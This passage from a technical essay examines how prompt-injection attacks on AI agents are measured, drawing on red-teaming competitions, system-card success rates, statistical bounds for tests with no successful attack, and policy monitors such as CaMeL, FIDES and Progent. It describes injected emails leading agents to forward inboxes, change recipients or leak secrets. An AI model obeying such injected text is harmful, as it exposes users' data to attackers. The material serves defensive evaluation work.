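The first 15 or 100 attempts don't determine the later values of h, which rise if the attacker learns something useful and fall if he keeps rewording a failed idea. In one experiment by Jain and colleagues, all the attackers had the same number of attempts, but only those with a record of earlier rounds won any contests, a difference that single-attempt rates would not have predicted.

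A measured curve therefore supports claims about budgets up to the largest one tested, against attackers who work the same way as those tested. Extending the curve a little, say from 100 attempts to 150, is a fair guess for replayed attacks. If the attacker learns, even this small extension needs evidence that the curve has flattened for several different attack methods.

### The 2026 competition

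Gray Swan's next large competition covered only indirect injection. It drew 464 participants, who made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models in 41 scenarios. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. For an attack to count, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. If an agent had sent the user's calendar to a stranger and then told the user, the attack would not have counted, even though the agent had failed to protect the calendar.

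Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. Success rates across models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families.

A rate per submission is hard to interpret when people choose what to submit, as the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues shows. For its Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic later worked with Gray Swan on a one-week bug bounty in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes in 11 new scenarios. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, which partly addressed the problem because nobody could inflate the rate by resubmitting a winning text. The organisers also hid which model was which.

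Attacks succeeded in 0.19% of attempts against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model in the contest was 14.29%. The Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, while the others ran as their developers offer them to customers, which may have included extra protections.

Because of the limit on successes, a participant who fails 99 times and then breaks a scenario contributes a success rate of 1%, even though he has achieved his goal. The 0.19% success rate is useful for comparing models that faced the same people under the same rules, but it doesn't measure how likely a determined expert is to succeed.

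### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic retired the ART benchmark in 2026 because its recent models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It now reports results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, developed with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. Participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios involving data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unintended payments. The benchmark uses 1,130 distinct attacks from these attempts, selected from those that transferred well between models. Testers replay the attacks without adapting them to the model under test.

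The card for Opus 5 gives these rates for success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

As in the bug bounty, the Claude models had no extra safeguards and the others may have had some. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, at least one of fifteen independent attempts against Sol would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that Sol's weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios.

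The low figures for Opus 5 show progress against these attacks. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones, since Jain and colleagues found that successful inputs usually failed on a different model. Anthropic reports three further tests. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Test and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
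|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, automated attacker | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use, professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The automated attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For the coding test, Gray Swan's attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new one. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases. Anthropic also calls the browser test adaptive, but its environments already contain the attacks, so it looks closer to a replay.

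In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts. The browser test used Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. All of these are model-level defences. Willison has linked to a 2026 report titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The report covers Anthropic's coding product, not the browser, but its title suggests that the zero in the browser test may not hold for auto mode in general.

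The computer-use results are the clearest evidence that vulnerability varies between scenarios. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Roughly one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario, so the average does not describe any individual scenario. In the browser test, about 48 successes fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and more than four in ten attempts worked in those 11.

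Safeguards can also lower the success rate per attempt without protecting more scenarios. With probes on, the rate for Opus 4.8 in computer use fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. The rise is probably chance, since one extra success is enough to break a scenario. A vendor who reported only the per-attempt rates could claim a 28% reduction in successful attacks, even though attackers who kept trying broke at least as many scenarios as before.

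Results for the same model vary widely between tests. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.19% of attempts in the bug bounty, 0.5% on the replayed benchmark, 7.03% in the coding test and 31.5% in the browser test. Mythos 5 came second on the benchmark, yet browser attacks succeeded against it in 71 of 129 scenarios. A buyer of a browser agent who looked only at the benchmark would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the unprotected model was.

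OpenAI's figures point to the same difficulty. In August 2026 it published results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the average attack success rates in its indirect tests were 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol was slightly weaker than the other two on these tests but much stronger on the Gray Swan benchmark. Both rankings may be correct, because the tests use different attacks and environments, and OpenAI's figures are rates per attempt.

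None of these rates carries over to a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning is about the model's alignment tests, but it applies equally to injection tests.

### The cost of a successful attack

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort because one attempt may be an automated query that costs a fraction of a cent, while another may take an expert an afternoon. A tester can instead report the hours, queries or money an attacker needed before the first success. These figures also show whether a defence makes attacks harder even if it doesn't stop them, and a bank or a hospital can compare them with what an attacker stands to gain.

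The easiest calculation is to divide attempts by successes. In the 2026 competition, this gives about 31 attempts per success overall, 200 for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This ratio can be far lower than the mean number of attempts needed to break a scenario, because some scenarios are much harder than others. In the mixture from the Opus 4.5 table, where each attempt has a 7.8% or 0.08% chance of success depending on the scenario, the average chance implies one success per 21 attempts, and about 22 attempts are enough to break half of the scenarios. But the mean number needed to break a scenario is over 500, because the hard scenarios need so many. If any scenario is immune, the mean is infinite. Testers should therefore report the median, along with the share of scenarios that remained unbroken when the attempt budget ran out.

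Cost also depends on the risk of discovery. Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality because real attackers don't know the target's exact set-up and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads the operator to block the attacker for good with probability d. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is:

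p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

Suppose a system blocks an attacker's account when it detects an attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being detected, he succeeds about half the time, however many times he is willing to try. If the chance of success falls to 0.2% and the chance of detection stays at 5%, he succeeds only about 4% of the time. This protection disappears if he can open new accounts freely or practise on his own copy of the product.

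Even an accurate cost figure can suddenly become obsolete. Most of the expense is in finding an attack that works, and reusing it costs almost nothing. If an attacker spends $5,000 developing a text and plants it where 10,000 vulnerable agents will read it, the development cost per agent is 50 cents. Once somebody publishes the text, other attackers can use it without paying to develop it. The strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 competition scenarios suggest that an attacker can often reuse an idea on tasks it wasn't designed for.

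Better tools can reduce the effort needed for a successful attack just as suddenly. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 withstood all 200 attempts in every computer-use scenario, and Anthropic said that it would develop stronger attacks. In the card for Opus 5, the automated attacker broke the later Opus 4.8 in half of the 14 scenarios. Opus 4.8 may be weaker than Opus 4.5, but it is at least as likely that the attacker improved. If so, a successful attack on Opus 4.5 always required less effort than the original test implied.

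The defender's own choices also affect how many attempts an attacker needs. In the coding test, turning off extended thinking raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44%, which cut the average from about 14 attempts per success to about six. An operator might do this just to get faster answers. A claim about attacker effort therefore needs to state the date, the exact configuration and the attackers' tools, and the vendor has to repeat the measurement when the configuration or tools change.

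## What a test with no successful attack shows

If every attack in a test fails, we can estimate an upper limit on how often future attacks will succeed, provided that the test attacks were independent and the future ones come from the same source. The test doesn't show that the success rate is zero, because a few hundred attacks can easily miss a rare weakness.

### The zero-success bound

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

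(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it in a medical journal in 1983 as a way to interpret studies in which the event being studied never happens.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests of AI models. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company, and may have a commercial interest in how buyers judge such tests, but the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

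| Attacks, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57%, or one in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14%, or one in 701 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 items, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Ruling out an attack success rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many tests with no successful attack.

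The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the particular agent that passed it. An agent whose true attack success rate is above the bound would pass less than 5% of the time. But if a buyer tests a hundred such agents, a few may pass by luck, and every one that passes will still have a rate above the bound.

With a policy gate that checks the agent's actions, none of the 240 attack scenarios in *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, led to an unsafe action. *NetInjectBench* also reports an upper bound of 1.58%. A bound is more informative to a buyer than "no unsafe actions" alone. The formula above gives 1.24%, which is lower because the paper uses the Wilson interval, which also allows for error in both directions.

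### From attacks to emails

The bound is a rate per attack. To estimate the harm to an email assistant's users, one also has to know how many emails contain attacks:

expected successes = emails read × share containing an attack × success rate per attack

Suppose the assistant reads a million emails and one in 1,000 contains an attack, so it faces 1,000 attacks. The upper bound on the expected number of successes is about 5.7 if none of 520 test attacks succeeded, and about 1.4 if none of 2,100 did. Applying the 0.57% bound to all the emails, instead of only the attacks, would give 5,700, which is a thousand times too high. If each success costs the company $10,000, the bound of 5.7 allows an expected loss of up to $57,000 per million emails.

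The true loss could be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate that fits the test results. It could also be higher than $57,000 if attackers hear that the assistant is worth attacking and send more emails. The tester can't measure in a laboratory what share of emails will be attacks.

### How much a clean result should change a buyer's mind

A buyer often wants to choose between two possibilities, for example that attacks succeed 1% of the time or half as often. Kaur measures the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the higher rate is true divided by its probability if the lower rate is true. For a clean result on n attacks, with a higher rate p and a lower rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half:

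likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The buyer multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is near 1, the buyer has learned almost nothing from the test. The table shows how 520 failed attacks change the odds for a buyer who started out thinking both rates equally likely.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate after the test |
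|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same result of no successful attacks is strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones, because an agent with either of the very low failure rates would nearly always have passed the test.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean tests needed to reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were:

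n ≈ −ln τ / (p × (1 − r))

Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay needs a τ of 0.01. To distinguish a 1% attack success rate from half that rate, this regulator needs 915 tests with no successful attack. Distinguishing 0.1% from half that rate takes 9,204 such tests, and doing the same for 0.01% takes 92,097.

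Any limit on the number of tests therefore implies a rate below which a clean result can't meet the standard. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent tests. The lowest workable rate is then about one in 72,000 for the weak standard of halving the odds, and about one in 11,000 for the regulator's standard. Kaur advises developers who suspect a rate below the workable minimum to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

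This limit depends on the assumed figure of 100,000 and on a formula for the hard task of distinguishing a rate from half that rate. By the rule of three, a buyer who only wants to exclude rates above one in 33,000 can do so with 100,000 tests in which no attack succeeds.

Kaur also shows that one successful attack is sometimes weaker evidence than none. In a test of 520 attacks, finding no successes is stronger evidence than finding one whenever the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 0.13%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one success even favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five successes on average. One success would still refute a claim that such attacks are impossible.

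### Telling a safe agent from an unsafe one

Kaur extends the formula to adaptive attacks by replacing the two rates with q₁, the chance that an attack procedure breaks an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the procedure fails in n independent repetitions:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

A high attack success rate is a poor reason to trust a test, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a red team breaks 90% of badly defended agents and 10% of well-defended ones, its failure against a new agent reduces the odds that the agent is badly defended by a factor of nine. If a second team breaks 90% of badly defended agents and 85% of well-defended ones, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five independent failures by this team reduce them by less than one failure by the first. If a team breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure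 is no evidence of how well the agent is defended.

Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, which is a system known to have the weakness. Testers can use the same agent with its defence switched off, but this probably gives too favourable a figure. An agent whose defence has a known hole would be a better control. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires an agent that testers already know to be acceptable. When testers can't measure q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for it, so that any error makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

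If an expert tries a hundred attack texts, adjusting each in light of the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the attempts aren't independent. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different person or a new automated attacker that has no access to the earlier results.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers met these limits decades before anyone tested language models. Civil aircraft are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running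 at once.

They also considered a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and project the falling failure rate forward. For one experimental program, the projection required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. A vendor who patches every successful injection and points to the downward trend is making a similar projection.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester has no other reason to trust the program, their analysis gives this probability that it will run for another t hours:

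t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. By the same reasoning, an agent that has resisted 520 attacks has about an even chance of resisting all of the next 520 from the same source. A tester who wants far more confidence than this has to get it from something other than the test. For example, a tester who has run a program for 1,000 hours without a failure, and who wants to conclude that the median time to first failure is a million hours, essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins.

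Flight-control systems are an imperfect comparison for agents. Butler and Finelli's test times are so long partly because a flight-control system processes many inputs per second, and engineers can rarely test it much faster than real time. They accept that tests could demonstrate extreme reliability in a feasible time if a system had infrequent inputs and each test was quick. An email assistant is closer to that case. It may face one attack a day in use, but a tester can run 2,995 simulated attacks at a minute each in about two days.

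In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program judging the results had become more important. For example, if that program misses half of all successful attacks, the true upper bound on the attack success rate is twice the calculated one. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and the testing budget.

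Aircraft software also has the advantage that the weather doesn't search for its bugs.

### Near-copies and the effective number of tests

The rule of three counts independent attacks, but a test suite usually contains families of attacks made from the same template. An agent that resists one member of a family will probably resist the others. PIPETTE's developers found this kind of duplication in automated collections, where thousands of successful attacks reused a few techniques. The usual correction, which statisticians developed for surveys, is:

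effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. ρ is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if all attacks in a family succeed or fail together. For a suite of 520 attacks in families of 25, a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective n to about 153 and raises the bound from 0.57% to about 1.9%. If ρ is 1, the effective n is about 21 and the bound is about 13%.

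Kaur warns that putting an effective n into the rule of three gives only an approximation. A model that lets the success rate vary between families, such as the beta-binomial, is better. Either way, the tester needs a value for ρ, which a run with no successful attacks can't provide because all its outcomes are the same. The tester could estimate ρ by running the same attacks against the undefended agent, or assume a high value to be safe.

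In the browser test for Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded with the safeguards on, in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Attempts on the same scenario are not independent, since the successes without safeguards were concentrated in 11 scenarios. It is therefore safer to count scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios where an attack succeeds within ten attempts. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt.

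Readers often can't make these corrections themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents reported the correlation between trials.

### Attackers do not draw at random

Even with a perfect correction for near-copies, the bound limits only the average success rate of attacks like the tester's. If one text in a million hijacks an agent every time and all the others fail, a test with 2,100 random texts would find no successful attack 99.8% of the time. But an attacker who keeps searching until he finds the text that works will succeed every time he uses it.

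For example, the fixed attack failed all 80 times against undefended GPT-5 Mini, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate, yet the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 75% of cases. The bound may well have been correct for the fixed attack, but it was no help in predicting how often the search attack would succeed.

Kaur argues that a test with no successful attacks puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something connects the test inputs to those met in use, because every failure could lie among inputs that the test almost never includes. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, but the comparison doesn't show how much they differ from real attacks.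 Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

A tester can get a more useful bound by sampling attackers instead of texts. Each trial is then a full campaign by a new attacker with a stated budget, and the bound applies to the share of such campaigns that succeed. If ten independent red teams all fail, the upper bound is still 26%, and 59 teams would all have to fail to lower it to 5%. The bound also covers only attackers similar to the ones the tester hired, with the tools they had at the time.

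### Estimating what the test has not yet seen

A list of failed attacks contains some information about the attacks missing from it. If many techniques have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. I. J. Good and Alan Turing turned this idea into an estimate, which Good published in 1953:

chance that the next attack is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / n

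If one type of attack makes up a share s of all attacks from a source, the chance that it is absent from n attacks and then appears in the next one is s(1 − s)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n attacks is n × s(1 − s)^(n−1). Dividing this second chance by n gives s(1 − s)^(n−1), which is nearly equal to the first. Summing over all types shows that the number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, is on average close to the chance that the next attack is of a new type.

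Software testers use the estimate in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to try to crash it. Böhme proposed this in *STADS* (2018) and tried it on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours the fuzzer had produced 63.6 million inputs and no crashes. Exactly one input had followed each of 447 paths through the code, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to about one in 1.3 million. Because no crash had occurred, any crash would have counted as a new type, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this figure as a measure of residual risk.

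The Good-Turing figure is a loose limit on the chance of a crash. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would have given a tighter limit of about one in 21 million after the first 12 hours. The Good-Turing figure is more useful for judging how much of the program the fuzzer has yet to explore and whether it is worth continuing. It applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate. The fuzzer also bases new inputs on earlier ones, which breaks the assumption of independence. In Böhme's experiments on six programs, the estimates still became more accurate as the inputs accumulated.

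An injection tester could do the same with techniques. If 1,000 attacks fall into 60 techniques, 12 of which occur once, the chance that the next attack from this source uses a new technique is about 1.2%. This estimate is rough because there are so few attacks. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the method a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.61/n, so the typical error with 1,000 attacks is up to 2.5 percentage points.

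A fuzzer can identify each path automatically, but a person has to decide whether two injections use the same technique. Broader categories leave fewer singletons (techniques seen only once) and so give a more reassuring estimate. A vendor could improve the estimate just by merging categories.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies bounds of this kind to AI systems and cites another application to AI evaluation from the same year. It aims to cover the situations that arise in ordinary use, which it treats as independent draws from a fixed distribution. That assumption is reasonable for a user's own requests but describes attackers poorly, because they look for whatever the tester has missed. No published work seems to apply the method to injection attacks on agents, where it could at least show that a collection of attacks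 has stopped producing new techniques.

### Whether any observation can show security

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident. This didn't prove that the password was secure, nor did it refute people who called it insecure.

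So nobody can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. Suppose a vendor tells a company that no agent is secure without the vendor's injection filter. The company could disprove this only by finding an agent that is secure without the filter, and it has no way to recognise one. If an unfiltered agent runs for years without trouble, the vendor can answer that the attackers haven't arrived yet. Herley concludes that new evidence can add to the list of supposedly essential measures but never remove any, so useless measures accumulate.

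Claims of improvement can be just as hard to refute. If companies with the filter suffer as many incidents as companies without it, the vendor can say that the filter is a second line of defence, or that attacks are too rare for a difference to show. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which a difference should appear. A claim that the filter halves the success rate of a specified attack search on a specified agent does this, and anyone could refute it by running the search and finding no reduction.

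His argument applies only to claims that a measure is necessary, and he says plainly that claims of sufficiency are falsifiable. For example, the claim "This filter is enough to stop injected emails from sending the calendar to strangers" would be refuted by a single injected email that did so. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) builds on this and proposes that security claims should be refined through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories are and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems are. On that view, a defence that has survived strong attempts to break it deserves more trust than one nobody has attacked, even though neither is guaranteed to hold.

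Herley's argument also doesn't affect a bounded claim about a rate, such as "at most 1% of attacks from this source succeed". That claim concerns a defined set of trials, and a test can support it or count against it at a stated confidence. Herley considers probabilities very useful when attackers have realistic limits on their knowledge and money. But an observed rate can't support a claim about every attack that anyone might devise.

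A proof can cover every attack, but only under assumptions about what the attacker cannot do. Herley points out that a successful attack exposes a mistake in these assumptions. If someone has proved that an assistant can write only to people in the address book, a single message to anyone else shows that one of the assumptions was false.

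## Proofs about enforcement outside the model

A proof about an agent can leave out the neural network by assuming that an attacker chooses every output of the model. Even then, an email assistant can't write to a stranger if ordinary software blocks every message to anyone outside the address book and no output of the model can change the address book or that software.

Security engineers call software in this position a reference monitor. James Anderson listed three requirements for one in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and Narisetty and colleagues use them to compare defences for agents:

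- The monitor checks every action. If the assistant can also share documents, and the monitor covers only email, the address rule has a gap.
- Nobody the monitor restricts can alter it. An assistant that can edit files must not be able to edit the file that contains the rules.
- The monitor is small enough for people to verify. A short program that compares addresses qualifies, but a language model that judges each call does not.

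CaMeL, FIDES and Progent place a monitor between the model and its tools. Progent's monitor checks only the name and arguments of a call, while the other two also track where the arguments came from.

### CaMeL

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the quarterly report to the accountant whose address is in Maria's latest email. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, describes the stages of the original system. For this request they would be:

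1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that fetches Maria's email, extracts the address, fetches the report and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in a variable.
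4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address has Maria's email as its source, and the report might have the company's staff and its accountant as readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the email. It can only change the quarantined model's answer, for example by replacing the accountant's address with the attacker's. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient to illustrate what the tags are for. A policy that allows the report to be sent only to its permitted readers would deny the call. The design therefore protects the order of steps, but protecting the report also depends on somebody having written the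 right policy.

According to Dongol, CaMeL's developers argued from its design that it was secure but did not prove it. Dongol has since analysed a small model of such a system. In one example, the plan reads the user's private notes and a stranger's email, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and sends it. Without tags, an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes. With tags, the reply counts as private because the notes went into it, so the monitor refuses to send it. This protection holds whatever the quarantined model outputs, but the monitor also refuses every harmless reply.

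CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens, according to developer figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model keep choosing actions while the agent works. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for trust and another for secrecy. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. The planning model's input is labelled too, so once it includes a stranger's email, FIDES's monitor treats the model's next tool call as untrusted and can refuse to send mail outside the company.

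This rule alone would stop the assistant from doing much after it read its first email. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context as the mechanism CaMeL and FIDES share. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, so it can still forward Maria's email to the accountant. But it can't "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" this way, because the right tool calls depend on the list's contents.

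For such requests, the planning model can ask a quarantined model a question that it must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label records the format, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email while rejecting free text. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or no, but may still be able to choose which answer the planner receives.

Costa and colleagues show that labels of this kind can enforce safety properties and explicit secrecy, which means that no secret, and nothing computed from one, reaches a forbidden destination as data. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of action.

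With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, some attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables is not enough without a monitor. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Because the policies also restricted the basic agent, these gains don't show how much the policies reduce task completion compared with having no defence. With the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

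### Progent

Progent can be added to an existing agent without changing the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list contains an instruction to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to follow it, but no rule allows sending email, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

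The model that writes the rules has read the hostile email too, and might propose a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent therefore gives each proposed policy to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. The solver checks whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If so, Progent applies the new policy automatically. If not, the change needs approval. The resulting guarantee is called monotonic confinement:

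calls allowed at step i + 1 ⊆ calls allowed at step i, unless someone approves the change

This holds whatever the model proposes. But the solver can only detect that permissions have grown, so the approver has to know which changes the user wanted. An email prompted the rules for Slack, and an email would also prompt a rule for forwarding the inbox. Progent can refer such changes to a person, deny them all or approve them all, though approving them all removes the guarantee.

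Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent stayed as useful as before on both, and only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. The large loss of usefulness in Narisetty and colleagues' test suggests that the agent may become much less useful when a weaker model runs it and writes the rules.

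### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

All three systems depend on policies. Dongol instead judges an agent by comparing it with a reference agent, so nobody has to specify what the agent may disclose.

The agents Dongol studies commit to a plan based on the user's request before reading anything untrusted. A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and a monitor allows or denies every tool call and every read of outside content. After reading hostile text, the model may insert a call that isn't in the plan. The attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when, and the inserted call can contain anything in the agent's memory. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content.

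Two runs t₁ and t₂ leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if:

Sec(t₁) = σ₁, Sec(t₂) = σ₂, Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) and Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂)

Here Sec is the user's secret data, Act is what the attacker wrote and Obs is what the attacker observed. He wrote the same thing both times but observed something different, so he can tell the two secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if:

for every two runs of the agent that leak the difference between σ₁ and σ₂, some two runs of the reference agent leak it too

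The matching runs must begin with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker's emails may differ. The definition therefore accepts an injection that extracts only the calendar, because a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent send it too. It does not accept an injection that extracts a private reset code, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

The definition can accept a serious leak because the matching emails may differ. Suppose the plan compares a stranger's guess with the user's PIN and replies "right" or "wrong", and an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, the reference agent would also reveal the difference if the stranger guessed one of them. The agent is therefore relatively secure, although the stranger learned the whole PIN in one attempt. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which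 rules out this leak by requiring that the reference agent's emails not depend on the secret.

Relative security also doesn't measure usefulness. A monitor that blocks every call passes, because it blocks the reference agent too. Removing a tool can even turn a pass into a failure. For example, if the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, an injection that leaks the same secret through a web request reveals nothing new. If the monitor then blocks sending but still allows web requests, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the web request counts as a leak.

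### Where the fence must stand

A fence is a rule that withdraws tools at a set point in the run. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email. The agent has looked up the user's account number and can fetch web pages, so an injection in the email could make it send the number to the attacker in a web request. The plan doesn't need the web, so the monitor can withdraw the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email, and the user still gets the summary.

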